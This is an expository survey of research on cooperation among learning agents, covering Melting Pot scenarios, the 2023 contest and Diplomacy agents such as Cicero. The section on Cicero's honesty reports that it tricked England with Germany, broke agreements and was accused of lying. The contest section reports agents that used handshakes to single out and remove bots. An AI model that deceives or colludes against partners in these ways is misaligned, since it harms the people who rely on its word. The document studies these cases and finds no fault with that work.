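All these agents have to stay with the partner they are given. An agent that can leave has a way to answer defection without retaliating. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) analyses a population of learners in which a player who cooperates loses $c$ and the partner gains $b$. Each learner has a single probability of cooperating and ignores earlier rounds, so it can't play tit for tat. Under a rule called out-for-tat, two players stay together only if both cooperated. Otherwise, the learner gets a new partner at random.

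Suppose half the population always cooperates, the other half always defects, and an episode lasts two rounds. A learner that defects in the first round gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability 1/2. A learner that cooperates keeps its partner if that partner also cooperated, which happens half the time, and otherwise gets a new one, so its second partner cooperates with probability 3/4. Cooperating in the first round therefore raises the learner's expected payoff in the second by $b/4$.

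In general the extra is $b$ times the variance of the cooperation probabilities in the population. Cooperating costs $c$ in each of the two rounds, so learning moves the population towards cooperation if

$$b\cdot\mathrm{Var} > 2c.$$

The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4, so $b$ has to be more than eight times $c$, although longer episodes make the condition easier to meet. If everyone cooperates half the time, the variance is zero, and nobody gains by keeping a partner because a new one is no worse. Russell and colleagues prove that if players always stay together or always change partners, regardless of how they played, the average course of learning leads everyone to defect.

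The opposite rule, under which players stay together only if both defected, works just as well over two rounds. It keeps pairs of defectors together and gives everyone else a new random partner. Under either rule, cooperation stops spreading before everyone cooperates. As defectors learn to cooperate, the population becomes more alike, so a random stranger becomes almost as good as a partner worth keeping.

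## Melting Pot: the same world with different payoffs

A player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma has two actions, and the payoff table shows which one is cooperative. Melting Pot, a collection of test games by researchers at DeepMind, puts similar incentives into small two-dimensional worlds where up to sixteen agents move around, collect items and get in one another's way. The agents have to learn what cooperation involves and then cooperate with agents they have never met. Several of the games share most of their rules and differ mainly in their payoffs.

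### Sequential social dilemmas

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) defines a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game in which everyone is worse off when each agent follows its individually best policy than when all cooperate, but a single defector could exploit the cooperators. Du and colleagues credit Joel Leibo and others with extending social dilemmas to such games in a 2017 paper.

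In Clean Up, one of the best-known examples, seven agents get a point for each apple they eat. The apples grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier, and above a certain level of pollution they stop growing. Cleaning the river earns no points, and an agent has to leave the orchard to do it. Each agent therefore scores more if the others do the cleaning. Two cleaners at a time are usually enough, so a newcomer also has to notice how many agents are already cleaning.

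In Commons Harvest, the danger is overeating. An eaten apple regrows at a rate that depends on how many uneaten apples are close by:

| Uneaten apples nearby | Chance of regrowing at each step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 2.5% | 40 steps |
| 2 | 0.5% | 200 steps |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 steps |
| 0 | 0 | Never regrows |

A game lasts 1,000 steps. An agent playing alone would leave the last apple in a patch until just before the end, but if other agents are present, it may take the apple early because one of them might take it first.

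### Substrates, bots and scenarios

In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) build each test, called a scenario, from a substrate and a background population. The substrate is the physical world, with its map, objects and rules. The background population is a set of unfamiliar agents, which they call bots.

Developers may train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like and by any method, but never with the bots. The trained agents are called the focal population. In the test, they play with the bots without further training. Since the focal agents already know the physical world, the test measures how they cope with new partners.

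The score is the focal per-capita return. Let $c_i$ be 1 if a focal agent fills seat $i$ and 0 if a bot does, and let $m$ be the number of focal agents. Then

$$\bar R(f\mid c,g)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\mathbb{E}\left[R_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N)\right],$$

where $R_i$ is the return of the player in seat $i$, and each policy $\pi_i$ comes from the focal population $f$ or the background population $g$. The bots' own returns don't count.

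Leibo and colleagues explain the design with a manufacturer of self-driving cars, who can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Scenarios therefore mix the two populations in different proportions:

| Mode | Who plays | Example from Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | More focal agents than bots | Four focal agents and three bots that never clean |
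| Visitor | More bots than focal agents | Three focal agents and four bots that rarely do anything but clean |
| Universalisation | Copies of one focal agent in every seat | Seven copies that must both clean and eat |

Some scenarios have equal numbers of tested agents and new partners. Universalisation mode has no new partners, but it shows what would happen if everyone behaved like a given agent. In a chemistry game where agents have to keep two food-producing cycles running, one trained population scored 238 per agent in self-play. When every player was a copy of the same member, they scored 1.5, presumably because each member had learned only part of the work.

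Specialists are also a risk in the other modes, because the test program draws each focal player independently from the trained agents. A population that relies on one agent to clean the river may have to play without it.

### Building the bots

Writing a new set of partners by hand for every scenario would take a lot of work, so the designers mostly train them. They choose a behaviour and reward a learning agent for game events associated with it. A bot rewarded for collecting "defect" items, for example, becomes a reliable defector. For more complicated behaviour, they train one network to pursue several goals and write a short script that switches between them. One such bot in Clean Up cleans only while others are cleaning. They then test each candidate in 10 to 30 games with other bots and discard those that don't behave as intended.

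This method can make a bot behave as if it had an ability it lacks. In one version of Commons Harvest, the apples grow in rooms with two entrances, so two agents have to guard a room together and rely on each other not to overeat. The learning agents of the time rarely managed this. The designers therefore penalised some bots during training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Each of these bots learned to guard one entrance and eat only the apples on its own side, which makes it a good partner for an agent that has learned to share.

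### Items that stand for strategies

Eight of the 21 original substrates have "in the Matrix" in their names. Agents collect items, each of which stands for an action in a matrix game. When one agent hits another with a beam, the game compares what they are carrying and pays both of them. If an agent carries $\rho_k$ items of type $k$, it plays action $k$ with weight $v_k=\rho_k/\sum_j\rho_j$, and its payoff is

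$$r = v^{\mathsf T} A\, v',$$

where $A$ is its payoff matrix and $v'$ holds the other agent's weights. An agent with three "cooperate" items and one "defect" item thus plays the prisoner's dilemma as if it cooperated three times in four. Against an agent with only "defect" items, it gets 0.25 and the other gets 3.25.

The 2021 versions used these payoffs for the games with a cooperative action:

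| Game and cooperative action | Both take it | Only the agent takes it | Only the other takes it | Neither takes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Stag hunt: hunt stag | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Chicken: give way | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Melting Pot also has versions of Bach or Stravinsky and rock-paper-scissors, and two games in which agents have to match colours. Agents move and see in much the same way in all of them, so these substrates are the closest thing to a controlled comparison of game types.

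The control is far from perfect, though. In the prisoner's dilemma each player has its own colour, so an agent can remember who defected, but in the colour-matching games all players look the same. Bach or Stravinsky has two roles, and nothing happens when two players with the same role meet. One version of rock-paper-scissors has only two players, who see less of the map. The bots also differ from game to game.

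Another rule in the 2021 version changed the players' incentives. After an encounter, the player with the lower payoff left the game for 200 steps, and in a tie the player hit by the beam left. Players therefore had a reason to outscore the other player or fire first that the payoff matrix doesn't include. For example, two agents that match colours each get 1 point, but the one that fires first can go on to meet others while its partner waits. This makes the game mixed-motive by the definition used so far, although its matrix is common-payoff.

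### The 2021 experiment

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with two general-purpose learning algorithms, A3C and V-MPO, and with OPRE, which is specific to games with several agents. They also trained a prosocial variant of each. Each agent trained for a billion steps in each substrate and then played in about 85 scenarios. For comparison, they included "exploiters", which trained in the test scenario itself, and an agent that acts at random.

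The table gives average returns for the two A3C variants:

| Situation | Selfish | Prosocial | Random | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag hunt:** self-play | 29.8 | 26.0 | 1.2 | – |
| Visiting stag hunters | 34.2 | 20.9 | 2.7 | 65.9 |
| Visiting hare hunters | 28.6 | 6.6 | 1.3 | 54.4 |
| **Bach or Stravinsky:** self-play | 10.8 | 10.2 | 0.4 | – |
| Visiting bots that choose Bach | 8.3 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 14.9 |
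| Visiting bots that choose Stravinsky | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma:** self-play | 7.1 | 20.0 | 0.9 | – |
| Visiting constant cooperators | 30.9 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 55.7 |
| **Clean Up:** self-play | 0.0 | 36.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Visited by three free riders | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the stag hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, the two variants did about equally well in self-play, but the prosocial agents scored much closer to random with new partners. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. That fits the scenario where an agent visits hare hunters, because an agent carrying only stag items gets nothing there.

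This explanation fits the other visits less well. The prosocial agent also did worse than the selfish one among stag hunters and among bots that always chose Bach, where nobody was defecting. Among constant cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, it earned less than a third of what it earned with its training partners. One possible reason is that "cooperate" items run short when everyone collects them, a problem the designers later noted in a similar scenario. The rule for ties may also have mattered. An agent that shares all rewards has little reason to care whether it or its partner has to leave, but only its own return counts in the test.

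The self-play scores in the prisoner's dilemma show what each variant had learned. Every encounter removes one of the eight players, so a round has at most seven encounters and a typical game of four rounds has at most 28. If everyone cooperates, each of the 28 encounters gives the two players a total of 6, for an average of 21 per player over the game. If everyone defects, the average is 7. The selfish agents scored 7.1 and were evidently defecting, while the prosocial ones scored 20.0 and were evidently cooperating.

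In Clean Up, only the prosocial agents kept enough apples growing to earn anything in self-play. V-MPO did best, with 189 per agent, but its score fell to 28 with three free riders and to 13.5 in universalisation mode, apparently because the agents depended on particular members to clean. Selfish OPRE agents did well when four bots did the cleaning, earning 331 compared with 69 for the random agent.

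Selfish agents did better than prosocial ones on average across the whole suite. Leibo and colleagues concluded that an agent would need to be selfish or prosocial depending on the situation. The individual scores are less certain because they come from a single training run per algorithm and substrate. For example, the selfish A3C agent did well with bots that chose Bach and badly with those that chose Stravinsky, perhaps only because it had settled on Bach in its one training run.

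A high score with new partners could also be weak evidence of an agent's skill. In one cooking game, none of the algorithms learned to make a meal in self-play. When placed in a kitchen with three competent bots, their agents scored between 125 and 212, while the random agent scored 199.

### What changed in Melting Pot 2.0

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) enlarged the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. It also lets players have different roles, with different actions and views. Most of the matrix games come in an "Arena" version for eight players and a "Repeated" version for two, which makes comparisons between games cleaner.

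The new rules also remove the advantage of coming out ahead in an encounter. Both players now leave afterward, for 50 steps in the Arena games and 5 in the Repeated ones, and both lose the items they had collected. Games no longer end at a fixed time, so an agent can't plan to defect in the last round. After 1,000 steps, a game has a 10% chance of ending every 100 steps.

The bots became more varied too. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent may meet a partner that never forgives a defection, one that forgives the first, or one that plays tit for tat with occasional mistakes. Another partner defects until the agent punishes it, then switches to tit for tat. An agent that always cooperates never discovers that punishment can get this partner to cooperate, while one that punishes too readily will permanently lose the unforgiving partner's cooperation.

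This time Agapiou and colleagues ran each training procedure three times. Selfish agents again did better on average, but prosocial agents now did best in the stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma, Clean Up and two versions of Commons Harvest. For the stag hunt, this reverses the 2021 result. The rules, the bots and the learning algorithms had all changed, so we can't tell from the experiments which change was responsible, but the new result shows that prosocial training doesn't inevitably lead to the earlier failure.

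The ranking of the algorithms also changed. V-MPO had come first in 2021 and A3C last, but A3C, renamed ACB, now came first. Agapiou and colleagues think this was mainly because they had given ACB a component that V-MPO already had, which keeps rewards on a common scale.

### The 2023 contest

In 2023, a public contest invited teams to train agents for four of the substrates. These were an eight-player prisoner's dilemma and a berry-planting game like the one Köster and colleagues had studied, along with Clean Up and Territory: Rooms. In Territory, nine agents start in separate rooms and earn a steady income from the walls they claim. They can also shoot one another out of the game permanently, which frees the victim's walls for others to claim.

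*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 73 teams submitted agents during the development phase, when they could study 22 public scenarios. For the final ranking, agents from 23 teams played 80 games in each of 51 held-out scenarios, and eight teams scored above the best baseline. Teams had already received scores on 12 of the 51 during a ten-day practice phase and could adjust their agents in response. The organisers later found that the held-out scenarios were more like the public ones than they had intended.

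The winning agents followed rules instead of learning. Their developers had written a separate set for each substrate and improved it by watching the results. In Territory, each agent began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots of the beam that claims walls, and treated any neighbour that did not perform the same sequence as a bot. Players that first saw each other later in the game had to fire the claiming beam to identify themselves. The agents then stayed out of the bots' firing range and tried to shoot them.

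The opening sequence is a handshake like the one Sarkar and colleagues tried to prevent in Overcooked, and it let the focal agents treat their own group and strangers differently. The winners used a similar trick in Clean Up, where their agents lined up along a wall before dividing into cleaners and eaters. Another leading team also looked for ways to tell its own agents from bots, and planned to have its agents take on an unpopular colour in the berry game.

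Such strategies could help the focal agents while harming everyone else. In one recorded game of Territory, two focal agents removed the only bot and then shared the territory. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low returns, especially when the teams used hand-written rules. The top two teams also ranked high because they did well in a few substrates, and they did badly in others. In an analysis of the winners' strengths, they ranked last of eight teams in the prisoner's dilemma, where they followed rules to prefer "defect" items.

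The organisers had defined cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare. They scored agents only on how well they achieved their goals, in scenarios where they judged that agents could do both. Trivedi and colleagues say they had expected that learning agents would not exploit the difference between focal agents and bots, but had not accounted for hand-written agents.

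But some scenarios come close to encouraging this behaviour. In one version of Territory, a single bot does nothing, and Agapiou and colleagues describe this as a chance for the focal agents to capture more territory. Removing the idle bot only takes its share, and isn't self-defence as removing an aggressive bot might be. The organisers planned a successor contest with language-model agents in a text-based environment called Concordia.

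### Whose return should count

Suppose eight focal agents and one bot hold equal shares of the territory. If the focal agents remove the bot and divide its share equally, each agent's share of the income rises from 1/9 to 1/8, a gain of 12.5%. The focal return therefore rises, while the total return of all nine players stays the same as long as no walls are destroyed. The bot's loss shows up only in its own return or in a measure of how evenly the income is divided.

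In the prisoner's dilemma, as in the earlier example with partners who always cooperate, the agent's own return favours defecting and the total favours cooperating. The table adds partners who defect and some other measures, using the payoffs from Melting Pot 2.0:

| Partner | Agent | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff | Total | Lower payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
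| Cooperates | Defects | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

An agent scored by the two players' total payoff, or by its partner's payoff, would do best by cooperating even with the defector, which would exploit it. Scoring by the lower of the two payoffs, or by their product, favours cooperating with the cooperator and defecting against the defector. This is closer to what most people would want from a cooperative agent that can look after itself.

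These two measures have their own weaknesses. The product, often called Nash welfare, depends on where the zero point lies. If we add 1 to every payoff, nobody's preferences change, but cooperating with a defector now gives a higher product (6) than defecting (4). The lower payoff doesn't have this problem, but it requires the players' payoffs to be in comparable units, and it ignores the better-off player's payoff. In a repeated game, the partner's response to being punished would also matter.

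Leibo and colleagues chose the focal return as their main measure because it is easy to interpret and works for every substrate, unlike the total return, which is always zero in a zero-sum game. They suggested the bots' average return as a secondary measure because the agents' effect on bots may indicate how they would affect people. They also suggested measuring how equally the bots' returns are divided.

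When they applied the first of these to their 2021 agents, the ranking changed. Prosocial agents had scored lower themselves, but the bots earned more on average with them than with selfish agents. In chicken, the bots' returns were much higher but slightly less equal, probably because not every bot could find a prosocial agent to take advantage of.

Which agent is better therefore depends on the purpose of the test. A car manufacturer may care most about how its own cars get through traffic, while a city would also count the delays they cause to everyone else. Trivedi and colleagues recommend that future contests use several measures of welfare and rank teams on each substrate separately. Simply reporting the focal and background returns side by side would have shown which agents gained at the bots' expense.

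### Training with different social preferences

Agents could also meet partners with different attitudes to other people's rewards during training. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed a measure from psychology called social value orientation. They express the division of rewards as an angle,

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\text{average reward of the others}}{\text{own reward}}\right),$$

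which is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° if it gets nothing. Each agent has a preferred angle $\theta^*$ and learns to maximise $r - w\,|\theta^*-\theta|$, its own reward minus a penalty for departing from that angle.

They trained populations of 30 agents, which played five at a time in versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest. In some populations all the agents had the same preferred angle, and in others the angles varied around an average. The table shows the group's total return, followed by an equality score that is 1 if all the agents earn the same and 0 if one agent earns everything:

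| Preferred angle | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 / 0.90 | −10 / 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 / 0.97 | 1 / 0.54 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 / 0.95 | 6 / 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 / 0.76 | 1,939 / 0.87 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 / 0.29 | 564 / 0.41 |

The uniformly altruistic populations produced a lot but divided it very unequally. Every agent wanted the others to have the apples, and a few agents ended up specialising in eating them. The mixed populations with an average of 75° avoided this inequality and did especially well in Clean Up. McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity leads to more general policies.

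Their data give this only limited support. They did not train a uniform population at 75°, so the mixed population's success could be due to its average angle rather than its diversity. At 45°, where they trained both kinds, the totals hardly differed. The agents also played only with members of their own population, so the scores don't measure how well they would do with new partners.

Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues later tested this in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023). They trained agents to respond to populations with varied social preferences, much as fictitious co-play trains a cook with partners of varied skill. This improved play with new partners in some situations. The agents had learned to behave differently with different partners, and Madhushani and colleagues think this explains the improvement.

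All such preferences depend on knowing how well the others are doing, but real partners don't reveal their rewards. In October 2026, Mohamed and colleagues removed the assumption that agents can see each other's rewards. Each of their agents learns to predict its own rewards, then uses what it has learned to estimate another agent's rewards from that agent's behavior. An agent that has learned that eating an apple is worth a point will assume that other agents also get a point for eating one.

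In Clean Up, agents with an aversion to inequality produced more when they guessed others' rewards than when they could see the true ones, and the worst-off agent earned more than twice as much. In Commons Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards produced the most, but almost all of the extra went to a single agent. The same agents met in every game, so these results don't show whether guessing helps with strangers, whose tastes may differ from the agent's own.

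### Later tests on parts of the suite

Later tests with new partners use different parts of Melting Pot. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) uses six substrates, including the stag hunt, chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and Clean Up. The mining game in which Yang and colleagues had the best results in October 2026 also comes from the suite. They tested their agents in 100 games with each of three official bots: a cooperator, a defector and one with mixed behaviour. That is a good result with three kinds of new partner in one substrate, but it can't be ranked against the contest entries, which each received a single score across four other substrates.

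## Diplomacy: alliances among seven players

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight for territory on a map of Europe, and only one can win. The game is zero-sum, but a player can hardly win without help, so an agent has to cooperate with partners who may later attack it.

### How two players gain at a third's expense

The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them contain supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and as many units, and the first to control 18 centres wins. On each turn, all players write down orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, carry an army across water, or support another unit. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support to succeed. Units can support those of other players, and much of the private negotiation before each turn is about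 such support. Promises aren't binding. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to judge one another's intentions from their moves.

Games often end in a draw. Researchers then usually give a player with $C_i$ centres the score

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}.$$

The scores add up to 1, so seven equally good players average 1/7, or 14.3%. Suppose that only three players are left:

| Situation | Player A | Player B | Player C |
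|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 12 centres, 37% | 11 centres, 31% | 11 centres, 31% |
| B and C each take two centres from A | 8 centres, 16% | 13 centres, 42% | 13 centres, 42% |
| B then takes three centres from C | 8 centres, 15% | 16 centres, 61% | 10 centres, 24% |

B and C each gain 11 points by attacking A together, but if C leaves its border with B unguarded during the attack, B can gain another 19 points by betraying C. The game is therefore mixed-motive for the two of them. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) notes that interactions between pairs of players are far from zero-sum even when players can't talk to each other.

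### Equilibrium policies that fail together

In a two-player zero-sum game, players can combine policies from different equilibria without loss. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) uses a small game to show that this no longer holds with three players. Each player chooses heads or tails. If all three match, they get 1/3 each. Otherwise the odd one out gets nothing and the other two get 1/2 each.

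Everyone choosing heads is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing tails, because in either case anyone who switched would become the odd one out. But if two players follow the first equilibrium and a newcomer follows the second, the newcomer gets nothing. Randomising doesn't restore the guarantee. If a player chooses heads with probability $q$, the other two can both choose the side she picks less often, and she averages only $\min(q,1-q)/3$. The most she can guarantee is therefore 1/6, half of an equal share.

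Brown and Sandholm (2019) make the same point with a game in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. The players are in equilibrium when they are evenly spaced, but there are infinitely many ways to space them evenly. If each player works out an equilibrium independently, the spots they choose probably won't be evenly spaced.

The heads-or-tails game also shows why alliances are hard to learn. Suppose the third player always chooses heads. The other two would get 1/2 each by both choosing tails. If one of them expects her ally to choose tails with probability $p$, then tails earns her $p/2$, while heads earns $p/2+(1-p)/3$. Heads is better unless she is certain her ally will choose tails, in which case the two choices are equal. When Hughes and colleagues trained agents on this game, the would-be allies ended up choosing heads unless they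 started exactly at the best joint policy.

Hughes and colleagues found that 54% of 1,000 random three-player games contained such a dilemma for some policy of the third player. Their definition of a social dilemma is broader than the one used so far, because it includes games where players refuse to cooperate only because they fear being let down. They then let agents sign contracts with each other, which helped the agents form alliances. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* describes Diplomacy agents that also negotiate binding contracts, but under the game's ordinary rules players must rely on promises that nobody enforces.

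### Training without human games

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible combinations of orders on a turn, too many to examine. DORA therefore uses one neural network to propose promising combinations and another to estimate each player's final score from the resulting positions. It computes an approximate equilibrium among the proposals for the current turn, plays it, and trains both networks on the result. It also tries changing a few neighbouring orders at a time to find good moves that the first network did not propose.

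The method was first tested in a two-player variant, France against Austria. DORA scored 87% in 26 games against top human players, who had been free to practise against it beforehand. A statistical correction for luck lowered the score to 78%. But an agent trained specifically to beat DORA won 90.5% of its games against DORA, so DORA, like KataGo, was both superhuman and highly exploitable.

In the seven-player game, one agent played a single seat against six copies of another. DORA's rivals included DipNet, which Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained on more than 150,000 games between people in *No Press Diplomacy* (2019). Another rival, SearchBot, adds a one-turn search to networks trained on human games. A third started from networks trained on human games and improved through self-play.

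| Other agent | DORA's score among six copies of the other agent | The other agent's score among six DORAs |
|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| Self-play from a human start | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| DORA from another training run | 7.5% | 3.2% |

DORA and SearchBot each did badly when alone among six copies of the other. A simple difference in strength doesn't explain this, because the stronger agent should have scored above 14.3% when alone. The last row is the strongest evidence against that explanation, because its two agents came from the same method and differed only in their random seeds. The agent with a human start, however, scored 36.3% among six SearchBots, while SearchBot scored 0.5% in the reverse test. We would expect such scores if the first agent were stronger and the two had similar habits.

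Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that separate runs reach incompatible equilibria. A support order works only if it exactly matches the supported move. For example, two allies may be able to attack either of two provinces equally well, but they waste the turn if one attacks the first while the other supports an attack on the second. A group that always chooses the same province will do well, but an outsider used to choosing the other will fail when playing with them.

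The scores don't rule out the other explanation familiar from Overcooked, that six unfamiliar players create positions the lone agent never met in self-play.

Self-play without human data works in some games with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm used it to train Pluribus, which beat elite professionals at six-player poker. The designers of Cicero, a later Diplomacy agent, suspect it worked because poker gives players few opportunities to cooperate.

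### Staying close to human play

In Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues prepared an agent for people by training it with a model of human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, combined such a model with self-play. They first trained a network to imitate the moves in human games. Its policy for player $i$, called the anchor policy, is $\tau_i$. When their agent plans a turn, it assumes that each player is trying to maximise

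$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i),$$

where $u_i$ is the player's expected return and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other players' policies. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\|\tau_i)=\sum_a \pi_i(a)\log\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)}$. This is zero if the two policies are the same, and large if $\pi_i$ often chooses actions that people rarely take.

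If $Q_i(a)$ is the expected return of action $a$ against the other players' current policies, the best policy under this objective is

$$\pi_i(a)\propto\tau_i(a)\,e^{Q_i(a)/\lambda_i}.$$

The weight $\lambda_i$ sets how much extra return a player needs before departing from human habits. Suppose people choose a cautious move 90% of the time and a bold one 10% of the time, and the bold move would raise the expected score by 5 percentage points (0.05):

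| $\lambda$ | Chance of choosing the bold move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 15% |
| 0.01 | 94% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% |

A very large weight reproduces the imitation network, mistakes included. A very small one lets self-play drift towards equilibria that people don't play.

People also differ in how closely they follow habit. The agent, Diplodocus, therefore assumes that each player's weight could be anything from 0.0001 to 0.1, but after the first turn it chooses its own moves with a weight of 0.0001. It expects the others to play somewhat like people and plays close to a best response to them. The training games use a similar penalty, so the network that estimates scores learns what positions are worth when play continues in a human-like way.

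For comparison, Bakhtin and colleagues trained BRBot, a best response to the imitation network alone. In games with a varied population of agents, BRBot averaged 18%, compared with 28% and 29% for two versions of Diplodocus and 13% for DORA. They explain that the imitation network makes bad mistakes more often than people do, and that a best response to it learns to rely on those mistakes. An agent that started self-play from networks trained on human games, but without the penalty, also fell short. It became worse at predicting human moves as training went on, and it averaged 15%.

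### A tournament without talking

Bakhtin and colleagues then organised a no-press tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was an AI but not which one. The organisers paid people by the hour rather than by result, to discourage collusion.

The table uses Elo ratings to rank the 43 participants, both people and agents, who played at least five games. The ratings account for the strength of the opponents and the country each participant played. The two versions of Diplodocus differ in the smallest weight used in training, which was 0.01 for High and 0.0001 for Low.

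| Player | Games | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% | 1 |
| Highest-ranked person | 13 | 25% | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% | 32 |

The standard error of each Diplodocus score is 4 points, so the tournament can't show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer. Three experts also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, and all three picked one as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

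Diplodocus departed from some human conventions. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), expert players recall that it played Germany, traditionally a land power, mainly as a naval power. Its opening committed it heavily to one alliance and made that alliance attractive to the intended partner. One player has since adopted a milder form of the opening but is uncomfortable with how much commitment the full version requires. So people can learn new conventions from an agent if its play is familiar enough for them to see what it is proposing.

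### Cicero's forty games

Cicero, introduced in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), plays the full game, including negotiation. It combines a planner like Diplodocus's with a language model trained on the messages from about 40,000 human games. The anchor policy now depends on the conversation as well as the board. If England offers to withdraw, for example, Cicero assigns withdrawal a higher probability, but also accounts for whether England would gain by breaking its word.

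Cicero uses its plan to form an "intent", a set of orders for itself and for the player it is talking to. The language model then writes a message to fit the intent. If Cicero plans to move into Bulgaria with Italy's help, for example, the message might ask Italy to support the move. A series of filters then removes messages that look nonsensical, contradict the intent or would harm Cicero's position.

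Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

Cicero's opponents didn't know they were playing with an AI. Nobody voiced that suspicion during a game, though one player did in a chat afterwards. Cicero sometimes sent messages that made no sense in the position or contradicted its own plans. Its designers think players overlooked this because time was short and people make similar mistakes. They expect longer negotiations to be harder for an agent, because players then discuss their plans in more detail.

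### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Players often lie in Diplomacy, but Cicero's designers wanted its messages to match its intentions. Each message was based on an intent, which for the current turn contained the orders Cicero planned to give. To teach the language model to follow intents, the designers labelled the human messages with intents, using a second model trained only on situations where the players seemed to be telling the truth. They described the result as "largely honest and helpful" to the players Cicero spoke with.

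The survey *AI Deception* (2023) disputes this description with examples from Cicero's games. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to trick England. It persuaded England that it would protect the North Sea, then told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another, it broke an agreement by attacking Russia. The survey also accuses Cicero of lying outright, and concludes that AI systems can learn to deceive even when their designers try to make them honest.

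The design described in the Cicero paper offers a partial defence. Cicero revised its plan every time it sent or received a message, and played the latest version. It could therefore make a promise that matched its plan and still break it the same turn. The paper also acknowledged, before the survey appeared, that some messages contradicted Cicero's plans. The filter meant to catch these contradictions caught only 65% of them in a test.

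This defence fits a single broken promise better than the trick on England. Cicero had agreed on the attack with Germany before it reassured England, so a later change of plan can't explain the reassurance. But the attack may have been meant for a later turn, and Cicero's intents for later turns came from a model that imitates people, not from the planner. Its promises about the future were therefore not firmly tied to what it would do, and people who play Diplomacy often make such promises in bad faith. The filter that protected Cicero's position could also block a message that revealed a planned attack, so Cicero could mislead a player by leaving things out, even if everything it said about the current turn was true.

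Part of the disagreement is about what counts as deception. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a later study of Cicero's games with people, separates lies from broken commitments. It asked human players to label messages as truthful or deceptive, and it counts a commitment as broken if, for example, Germany agrees to move to Sweden and then attacks England in Norway. The study treats this as deception even if Germany meant what it said, because England has relied on a false belief. By that standard, Cicero deceived players whenever it broke an agreement with them, whatever it was planning when it agreed. The designers' claim was only about how well a message matched Cicero's plan at the time, and they didn't claim a perfect match.

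The broader standard is more useful to a new partner, because a player who trusts a promise and leaves a border undefended loses the same centres whether the promise was a lie or the plan changed later. Cicero also didn't account for how its messages would affect its relations with other players over the rest of the game.

### General-purpose language models at the board

Since 2025, researchers have tested how language models play Diplomacy without special training in the game. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), the tested model plays France in 20 games, and the same small model, Devstral-Small, plays all six other powers. Between 6% and 14% of the orders were invalid.

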